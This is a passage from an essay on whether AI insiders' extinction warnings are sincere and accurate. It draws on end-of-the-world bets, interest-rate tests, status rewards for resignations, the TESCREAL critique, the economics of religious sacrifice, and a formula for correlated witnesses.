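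Caplan's side of the bet is no better evidence of what he believes about AI. Savings that earned 2 percent above inflation would have turned his $100 into $129 by 2030, and they would be as worthless as Yudkowsky's promise if everyone were dead. As long as Yudkowsky pays, Caplan does better by betting than by saving, whatever he thinks about AI. Caplan called it mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent after inflation.

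One commenter said the stakes were trivial compared with the two men's incomes. Another pointed to the risk that Yudkowsky might not pay, which is greater if he is sincere, because someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save. Yudkowsky himself wrote that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the odds. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, so he proposed the bet partly as a joke about using Caplan's luck to save the world.

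Another commenter reported an older bet, in which they paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone built a superintelligence with the wrong goals and the world survived. An ordinary loan couldn't replace this bet, because Yudkowsky owes money only if that happens. If he expected at least to break even, he put the chance of that outcome at no more than about 1 percent. But he would also owe nothing if nobody built a superintelligence, and he received only $10.

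*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet, with Greg Colburn, who received $250 and will owe an inflation-adjusted $500 if the world survives until 2030. That is less than four years away, so Colburn is paying at least 19 percent a year for the money, and cheap credit is a much better alternative for him than it was for Yudkowsky. Accepting such terms is stronger evidence of pessimism, or of wanting to make a point, but Colburn risks only a few hundred dollars, and neither he nor Yudkowsky is a lab insider.

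Caplan adds that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their final years, though he thinks they obviously would if they took their view seriously. His argument might apply to someone nearly certain of doom. But someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent has a 90 percent chance of still owing the money, and repayments usually start long before the predicted catastrophe. A pessimist might also think their last years are better spent working to prevent the disaster than enjoying luxuries.

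### What interest rates can test

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) apply similar reasoning to the whole economy in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They argue that if investors expected AI to transform the world soon, interest rates would be high. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and people who expect to be rich would rather spend now. In both cases less money is available to lend, so borrowers pay more for it.

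Their basic equation is

r = ρ + σg

where r is the interest rate after inflation, g is economic growth, and σ is how strongly people want to keep their spending even over time. The remaining term, ρ, is how much people discount the future, including because they might die. In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1. Raising growth from 2 percent to 30 percent then raises the interest rate from 3 percent to 31 percent. At the end of 2022 the actual rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6 percent after inflation. They concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or the market was badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could profit by borrowing.

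The equation is less sensitive to extinction than to explosive growth. A 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade is about 1 percent a year, so if every investor agreed with Hubinger, rates would rise by only about one percentage point. A 50 percent chance within a decade, close to what Soares expects, would raise them by about seven percentage points. Low rates are therefore stronger evidence that investors disagree with Soares than that they disagree with Hubinger.

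Some evidence suggests that people who expect to die early act on that expectation. Chow and colleagues cite research on people with the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years. Those who learned earlier that they had the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more and spend more on education. A few studies also found that during the Cold War, people saved less if they thought nuclear war was more likely, though Chow and colleagues consider this evidence severely limited. People with a diagnosis can be much more certain about their future than an engineer who puts the risk from AI at 10 percent, so these studies don't show that a sincere engineer would behave the same way.

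Several economists dispute what interest rates show about AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI leads to products nobody can buy today, such as a treatment for aging, people may want to save for them. Chow and colleagues accept that rates would rise less if only a few people expected to benefit.

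Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell, the opposite of what this theory might lead people to expect. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and rates stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

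In a simple model, that would mean that each release made investors expect slower growth in consumption or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, including extinction. But Andrews and Farboodi note that rates could also fall if AI enriched people who save much of their income, or if it improved the government's finances and made its bonds safer. They conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. A low interest rate is therefore no longer good evidence that the market dismisses AI. In March 2026 Basil Halperin, one of the three economists who proposed the test, was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth had not shown up in rates, according to Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

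Even a perfect version of this test would measure the beliefs of government bond traders, hardly any of whom train AI models. If investors are good forecasters, the test provides evidence about whether the warnings are true, but an insider can sincerely disagree with the bond market. Testing insiders' sincerity this way would require their own financial records. An investigator could compare the debts and savings of employees who warn of extinction with those of equally paid colleagues who don't, but would also have to ask both groups how rich they expect AI to make them.

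## How status and shared ideology reward the same acts

An insider's financial records could show how much money a sacrifice cost, but not how much admiration it brought. Many insiders have friends, former colleagues and possible future employers who already think AI could kill everyone, and who admire people who give something up because of that risk.

That admiration is a status reward. It can lead someone to resign with a warning they don't believe, which makes a resignation weaker evidence of sincerity. The same community can also influence insiders through ideology, the beliefs and values its members share and teach to newcomers. Ideology works mostly by changing what people believe, so someone who learned to fear AI from friends is sincere when they say they fear it. But if a hundred people took their forecast from the same few writers, they shouldn't be counted as a hundred independent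 forecasters, because they will all be wrong if the writers are. Ideology therefore weakens the evidence that the warnings are accurate, but has little effect on the evidence that they are sincere.

### What people gain by leaving

In 2024 a user of the LessWrong forum, simeon_c, proposed that AI safety funders give Kokotajlo "some money or social reward" for refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and argued that this would also encourage future employees to refuse. simeon_c thought repaying Kokotajlo's whole loss might be too much to ask of funders, but another user considered trying to raise a substantial part of it. Nobody in the discussion reported paying Kokotajlo.

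Payments like this would make a refusal less revealing. Suppose refusing costs $1 million and funders reliably repay $800,000. The net cost falls to $200,000 for believers and pretenders alike, so more of both will refuse. That should please a funder who wants as many insiders as possible to speak freely, but it makes it harder to tell which insiders are sincere. Another commenter suggested paying for a lawsuit instead, to establish that OpenAI could not take vested equity from people who refused to sign. A victory would have freed every former employee to criticize the company, but refusing to sign would no longer have been evidence of sincerity, because it would have put no equity at risk.

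In the same discussion, one commenter argued that anyone who had signed such an agreement with a major AI developer, especially one that banned criticism, should probably never hold a leadership position in AI safety. Another, who had signed about three ordinary confidentiality agreements with OpenAI, objected that these are harmless, but agreed that a secret promise not to criticize a company should rule people out of roles where their silence might look like approval. The rule has a sensible purpose, since a policy adviser who may not criticize OpenAI is of little use. But for people who hope to work in AI safety, it also in effect rewards refusing to sign.

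Kokotajlo also became well known. About five months after he left OpenAI, TIME put him on its list of influential people in AI. The entry describes the equity he risked before discussing his views on AI, and credits his choice with fueling a wider conversation about safety. He went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that in April 2025 published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. The story of turning down $2 million, which few forecasters can tell, may have helped his forecasts find readers, though they might have found them anyway.

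By 2026, an insider thinking of resigning could look at Kokotajlo's career and expect a public warning to attract notice. Coxon's warning sent "shock waves" through the AI industry and far beyond it, according to The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*. There was also more paid work for people who left, at organizations such as METR and LawZero.

People who leave also lose colleagues and perhaps future job offers, and strangers accuse them of belonging to a cult or of developing a conscience only after making their money.

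How much ridicule hurts depends on who it comes from. An insider whose friends all fear AI may not mind the contempt of venture capitalists, and may even gain respect among those friends for enduring it. For the same reason, sacrifices that look more painful can bring larger rewards. In *The Market for Martyrs*, an economic study of religious extremism, Iannaccone (2006) observes that making a suicide attack more difficult or costly tends to increase the fame and honor of those who succeed. Admiration can also grow with the size of a peaceful sacrifice, such as resigning from a technology company.

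Suppose each dollar that a person gives up brings admiration they value at k dollars. If the sacrifice costs C, the net cost is

C − kC = (1 − k)C

Someone who values the admiration at 60 cents for each dollar lost (k = 0.6) bears a net cost of $400,000 for a $1 million sacrifice. Someone indifferent to admiration (k = 0) bears the full $1 million. If k is greater than 1, a larger sacrifice leaves the person better off than a smaller one, which reverses the usual rule that bigger losses are better evidence. Few people are likely to value admiration that highly when giving up their whole savings, but k could easily be above 1 for someone rich who gives up a sum they will hardly miss.

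### Why a visible sacrifice persuades

Sincere people also have a reason to let others see what they gave up. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that people learn more readily from what others do than from what they say, because actions are harder to fake. The usual example is a stranger who says a mushroom is edible. The stranger might be mistaken or lying, but if they eat it, they must at least believe it is safe. Researchers call such acts credibility-enhancing displays.

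Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues (2018), in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods*, tested the idea on a campaign in which volunteer organizers encouraged their neighbors to sign up for home solar panels. The campaign covered 58 towns with 1.4 million residents. Organizers who had installed panels through the program themselves recruited 62.8 percent more residents than those who had not. A near-final draft gave the figure as 38 percent, for 56 towns, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

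Enthusiastic organizers might have been more likely both to buy panels and to recruit well, even if the panels themselves persuaded nobody. The draft therefore compares organizers by whether their roofs were suitable for solar panels, which affects whether they can install them but should not affect how hard they campaign. The effect remained, which makes it more likely that installing panels helped to persuade people.

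Online experiments then examined why. In one experiment, 200 people read an appeal from an organizer and rated how likely they would be to install solar panels, from 1 to 7. The average was 5.06 if the organizer had installed them and 3.97 if not. In another experiment, participants also read that they had accidentally overheard what the organizer really thought of solar power. The average was 4.89 for an organizer who had no panels but privately believed in them, and 2.46 for one who had panels but privately doubted them. So people had been treating the panels mainly as a clue to what the organizer believed, and the panels mattered much less once people knew the belief directly.

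Outsiders rarely know what AI insiders think in private, so a visible sacrifice helps an insider convince them. An insider who sincerely believes a warning could help prevent a disaster has good reason to give something up and mention it in interviews. An insider who fakes that belief to gain an audience has good reason to do the same, so outsiders can learn little from the publicity about whether someone is sincere.

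A movement that wants converts also has reason to publicize its members' sacrifices, whether or not the members seek attention. The solar study measured how many people an organizer persuaded, not whether the panels were a good purchase. An organizer who sincerely misjudged the savings could have been just as persuasive.

### The charge that AI risk is a creed

Some critics trace belief in AI risk to an ideology that believers share with the people building AI. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known version of this argument in 2024. They call the ideology TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, these movements hope to improve human beings with technology, settle space, create superhuman intelligence, reason better,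 do good more efficiently and protect the far future.

DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, presents Gebru and Torres's paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an answer to how general AI became a dominant goal. According to the summary in Jaiswal (2025), also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace the seven movements to twentieth-century eugenics through transhumanism, which eugenicists first developed. They argue that the movements share members and a habit of ranking people by intelligence, and that current and former billionaires have given them tens of billions of dollars. They also see a resemblance to religion, with AI promising either paradise or apocalypse. The people who warn of the apocalypse often think the paradise is worth the risk. Gebru and Torres argue that talk of existential risk lets companies present themselves as protectors of humanity while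 avoiding responsibility for harm their products already cause.

Gebru and Torres's criticism of TESCREALism can hold even if its believers are sincere. Torres has called it "a new, secular religion", and many religious people sincerely believe in paradise and apocalypse. This criticism differs from the suspicion that warnings about extinction are advertising. A resignation does little to answer it, because people also give up jobs for their religion.

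Brennan's reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that many arguments in Silicon Valley depend on assumptions that outsiders would find strange, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very odd. But people who share these assumptions disagree about almost everything else. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects AI to kill everyone, while Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI will cost lives. Gebru and Torres count both men as TESCREALists. If people with the same ideology can either fear AI or want it sooner, the ideology cannot by itself explain why some lab insiders are afraid.

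Brennan also complains that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. As for religion, atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and Brennan sees nothing sinister in that. Brennan argues that the real disagreement is about facts, because whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI might cause extinction within 30 years.

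That reply deals well with the claim that AI risk depends on exotic values, since anyone who expects to die with everybody else has reason to object. It is less convincing about how people come to accept the facts. Whether AI might cause extinction within 30 years is a matter of judgment, which depends partly on which arguments people have read and whose opinions they trust. A community can influence both without asking anyone to accept its philosophy.

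The labs also hired and raised money within this community. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who appear on Gebru and Torres's list of donors, invested in Anthropic when it was new, and some researchers joined frontier labs because they already feared AI. An outsider who learns that many of Anthropic's employees fear extinction should therefore keep in mind that some of them already did when they were hired.

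None of this makes the warnings false, and neither would a history in eugenics. Medical students learn from teachers and textbooks that germs cause disease, and most never do the original experiments. The origin of a belief matters mainly when someone uses the number of believers as evidence.

### Sacrifice as proof of loyalty

Even a group whose members share a belief needs to know who is committed to it. *Sacrifice and Stigma* (Iannaccone, 1992) explains why groups with strange and apparently wasteful demands often thrive. It treats a religious group as a club whose members benefit from one another's participation. For example, a congregation that sings loudly is more enjoyable for everyone in it. But free riders can enjoy the singing while contributing little, and the group cannot easily measure each member's effort.

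A burdensome rule can solve the problem indirectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a group's members contribute 10 hours a week and the other half contribute 2. Each member's enjoyment equals the average contribution, which is 6. The group then requires everyone to wear odd clothes. Embarrassment lowers the enjoyment of casual members by 11, but that of dedicated members by only 3, because they spend little time with outsiders. The casual members leave, the average contribution rises to 10, and each remaining member ends up with 10 − 3 = 7, which is more than the original 6 even though the clothes themselves are useless.

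Iannaccone's model assumes only that members are rational, with no special religious motive, and he extends it to fraternities, political parties and work groups. Econlib's *Religious Fundamentalism and the Art of Motorcycle Club Maintenance* applies the model to elite academics, who look down on colleagues who do paid consulting. The proposal to bar people who sign silencing agreements from AI safety leadership could work similarly, by keeping out people who wanted both OpenAI's money and the movement's respect. Unlike a requirement to wear odd clothing, it also has an obvious practical purpose.

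In a group like this, a sacrifice is evidence of commitment to the group, which is not quite the same as belief in its doctrines. The casual members in the example might believe everything the group teaches but leave because they dislike the clothes, while a dedicated member might have private doubts but stay because they like the other members.

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, examined whether sacrifice holds groups together, using records of the rituals and restrictions that 83 American communes imposed on their members in the nineteenth century. Religious communes that demanded more of their members tended to last longer, but secular ones did not. Sacrifice alone did not seem to keep people together, and shared religious belief may have made the sacrifices effective. But communes were not assigned their rules at random, and a commune that was going to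 last anyway may have been able to demand more.

Findings on whether religion itself helps communes survive are mixed. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, cite an earlier study of 143 communes in which 63 percent of the religious ones survived for ten years, compared with 17 percent of the secular ones. Their own study of 454 modern American communes controlled for other differences and found no significant direct effect of religion on survival between 1995 and 2000. A commune's size, its age and whether it owned its land did matter. They also recorded whether communes charged a joining fee or pooled their income, but they don't name either among the significant factors. Their study makes the older results look less general but doesn't overturn them, because it covered only five years and drew its sample from a directory that communes chose to appear in.

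Religious communes may also last because nobody can check their main promise. Bader and colleagues describe a theory that members who expect their reward in the afterlife are not disappointed when life in the commune is hard. Fear of AI differs because its predictions can be checked within believers' lifetimes. Coxon wrote only that extinction before 2030 could happen, but if it hasn't happened by 2031, believers will have to explain why.

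### When belief comes after commitment

Belief can also follow involvement instead of causing it, which is the main reason ideology somewhat weakens the case for sincerity. Iannaccone reviews research on new religious movements of the 1960s and 1970s, including a study of the Unification Church when it had about a dozen members in San Francisco. All of them were connected by friendships that predated their contact with the group, which had not yet converted a stranger. The first three converts were neighbors, followed by some of their husbands and then by friends from the husbands' work. When researchers asked members why they had joined, they cited the truth of the doctrine, although many had found it odd when they first heard it.

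Strong beliefs often developed slowly after people joined, and sometimes never did. People could make large sacrifices while having serious doubts. If the same is true of people who fear AI, an insider might resign partly because their closest friends had already resigned, and only later become fully convinced of their own explanation. By the time a journalist heard it, the explanation would be sincere but not an accurate account of the decision. Writing from before the decision, such as O'Callahan's blog, is more reliable on this point than an interview after it.

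The research gives less support to critics who use the word "cult" to suggest that believers have lost their reason, since people joined and left such groups for reasons that made sense to them. Iannaccone reports that typical converts were healthy, intelligent and well educated, and that claims of brainwashing did not hold up when researchers examined them. Of people who visited a Unification Church center at least once, fewer than 1 in 200 were still in the movement two years later.

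People who left often reinterpreted their past too, and their accounts of misery and exploitation inside the groups often turned out to be exaggerated or false. This is a reason to be cautious about former employees who describe a lab as rotten, especially when nobody else can check any of their claims. The same caution applies to Torres, a former longtermist philosopher who decided that the ideology was harmful and has received death threats and harassment. Their willingness to put up with this is evidence that they mean what they say about longtermism, but not that they are right.

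### Martyrs and eyewitnesses

In 1794, the English clergyman William Paley argued that the suffering of people who claimed to have witnessed Christian miracles was evidence that Christianity was true. He said they spent their lives in "labours, dangers, and sufferings" voluntarily and solely because they believed what they reported, and that there was no satisfactory evidence that witnesses to any other comparable miracles had done the same.

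Paley argued first that the witnesses were sincere, since people rarely suffer for a story they know they invented. He then argued from their sincerity to the truth of their testimony, which requires that they were there. Someone who says they saw a dead man walking is lying, mistaken, or right. Paley hoped that evidence of sincerity would rule out lying and that the nature of the events would rule out a mistake. He therefore limited his claim to original witnesses. People have died for many religions that contradict one another, so a later convert's death can show only how strongly the convert believed.

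Status rewards weaken even the inference that someone who makes a sacrifice is sincere. Iannaccone notes that Christians in Roman prisons who refused to give up their faith were far more likely to be released than executed. Other Christians visited them, praised their courage, and treated those who survived as heroes. He still thinks the martyrs acted deliberately and rationally. But it is hard to be sure that anyone suffered "solely" because of a belief when their friends admired them for it.

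An insider's sincerity doesn't show that a forecast of extinction is true, because nobody has witnessed the event. Insiders can witness other things, such as the result of a safety test or what an executive said in a meeting. Coxon reports that executives express more fear in private than in public. He could have heard this himself, so evidence that he is sincere makes the report considerably more likely to be true. If he is sincere in warning that AI could kill everyone, he isn't making it up, but he could still be wrong, as sincere forecasters often are.

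An example with invented numbers shows how little the second conclusion gains. Suppose a sacrifice raises the chance that an insider is sincere from 50 to 91 percent, as in the earlier calculation. Suppose also that warnings from sincere insiders turn out to be right 20 percent of the time, because they have thought about the subject, and warnings from insincere ones 10 percent of the time. Before the sacrifice, the chance that the warning is right is

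0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%

Afterwards it is

0.91 × 20% + 0.09 × 10% ≈ 19%

The observer has become almost sure that the insider means it, and only slightly more inclined to believe it.

### Ten witnesses who count as two

Agreement among hundreds of insiders can be better evidence than one insider's opinion, as believers might reply, but how much better depends on how likely they all are to make the same mistake. Suppose the insiders' estimates of the risk have errors of the same typical size, and let r be the correlation between any two insiders' errors. If r is 0, knowing one person's error doesn't help you predict another's, while if r is 1, they are all wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

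Averaging the estimates of n people with unrelated errors divides the variance, a measure of how far the average is likely to be from the truth, by n. If the errors are correlated, averaging multiplies the variance by (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n instead. The group is therefore only as informative as a smaller number of independent people, given by

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For ten witnesses whose errors correlate at 0.5, this is 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8. The table gives the result for larger groups, including the 867 people who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement by name on its first day.

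| Correlation between errors | 10 witnesses count as | 100 witnesses count as | 867 witnesses count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 867 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between witnesses is r, they count as at most 1 ÷ r independent witnesses, however many there are. At a correlation of 0.5 the limit is two, and ten people almost reach it. Even at a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice in ordinary conversation, 867 signers count as about ten independent witnesses.

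Nobody has measured r, the correlation between lab insiders' errors. It can't be inferred from their agreement, because people who answer independently will also agree if the evidence is clear. It depends on whether insiders share sources of error, such as the same misleading experiment, the same influential essay or a wish to fit in. Insiders at different labs see different unpublished models, which should reduce r. But they read many of the same papers, move between the same companies and often know each other, which should increase it.

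The formula also applies to people who dismiss the risk of extinction. A thousand software investors who all dismiss it may have no more than two or three independent opinions among them.

It also shows that an independent outsider would add far more than another insider. At a correlation of 0.5, an eleventh insider raises the total from 1.82 to 1.83. An equally well-informed outsider whose errors were unrelated to the insiders' would raise it by 1, to 2.82, which is about 66 times the increase, as long as observers gave the outsider's opinion its proper weight. In practice, nobody who knows much about AI is completely independent of the people who build it, but even partial independence helps a lot.

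### Sacrifices that neither reward explains well

Acts that came before anyone could expect a reward are better evidence of sincerity. Kokotajlo refused to sign before simeon_c proposed paying him and before TIME put him on its list. As a LessWrong user, he could guess that some people would approve, but in April 2024 no close precedent showed that a little-known researcher could become famous this way. Hinton's resignation had attracted enormous attention a year earlier, but he was already famous. Coxon had Kokotajlo's example, and so will everyone who resigns later. These later resigners may be just as sincere, but observers have less reason to be sure of it.

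However, holding a belief early doesn't make it independent. Someone can join a movement when it is small and unpopular and still get all their opinions from it.

A resignation over AI risk is better evidence when the insider's own friends disapprove of it. An insider who socializes mostly with people who fear AI will probably gain their respect by resigning, while one whose friends are all trying to get rich from AI may lose some of them. The second insider's resignation is better evidence of sincerity. If those friends also disagreed about the danger, it is better evidence of independent judgment too, because the insider did not get the belief by fitting in. By the same reasoning, special weight would go to a prominent AI safety researcher who announced that the risk was much lower than they had thought, or to a critic who had called extinction talk a distraction for years and then admitted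 to being afraid, because each would disappoint the people whose approval they were used to.

Observers would need to know who an insider's friends are, which press reports seldom make clear. O'Callahan is a partial exception. He appealed to his faith and described colleagues who were more willing to quit over an erotic chatbot, and neither suggests that he resigned to please a community that rewards fear of AI.

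People outside the movement are the best check on a mistake its members share. The machine learning researchers who answered the 2022 survey are one such group, since most of them didn't work at a frontier lab or belong to any of Gebru and Torres's seven movements. Their typical answer of 5 percent gives some support for taking the risk seriously, but much less for believing that catastrophe is likely.

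Hinton and Bengio are useful witnesses for a similar reason. Both had built their careers long before fear of AI was common among researchers, and both had reason to hope that their life's work would do no harm. Their testimony would add little if the movement's own arguments had persuaded them, but both were reacting to the technology. Bengio says the release of ChatGPT changed his mind, and Hinton came to expect general AI much sooner than he once had. Their judgments may not be independent, though, because they were reacting to much the same advances and have known each other for decades. If they count as outside witnesses, so does Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, has watched the same advances, and dismisses the idea that AI will wipe out humanity.
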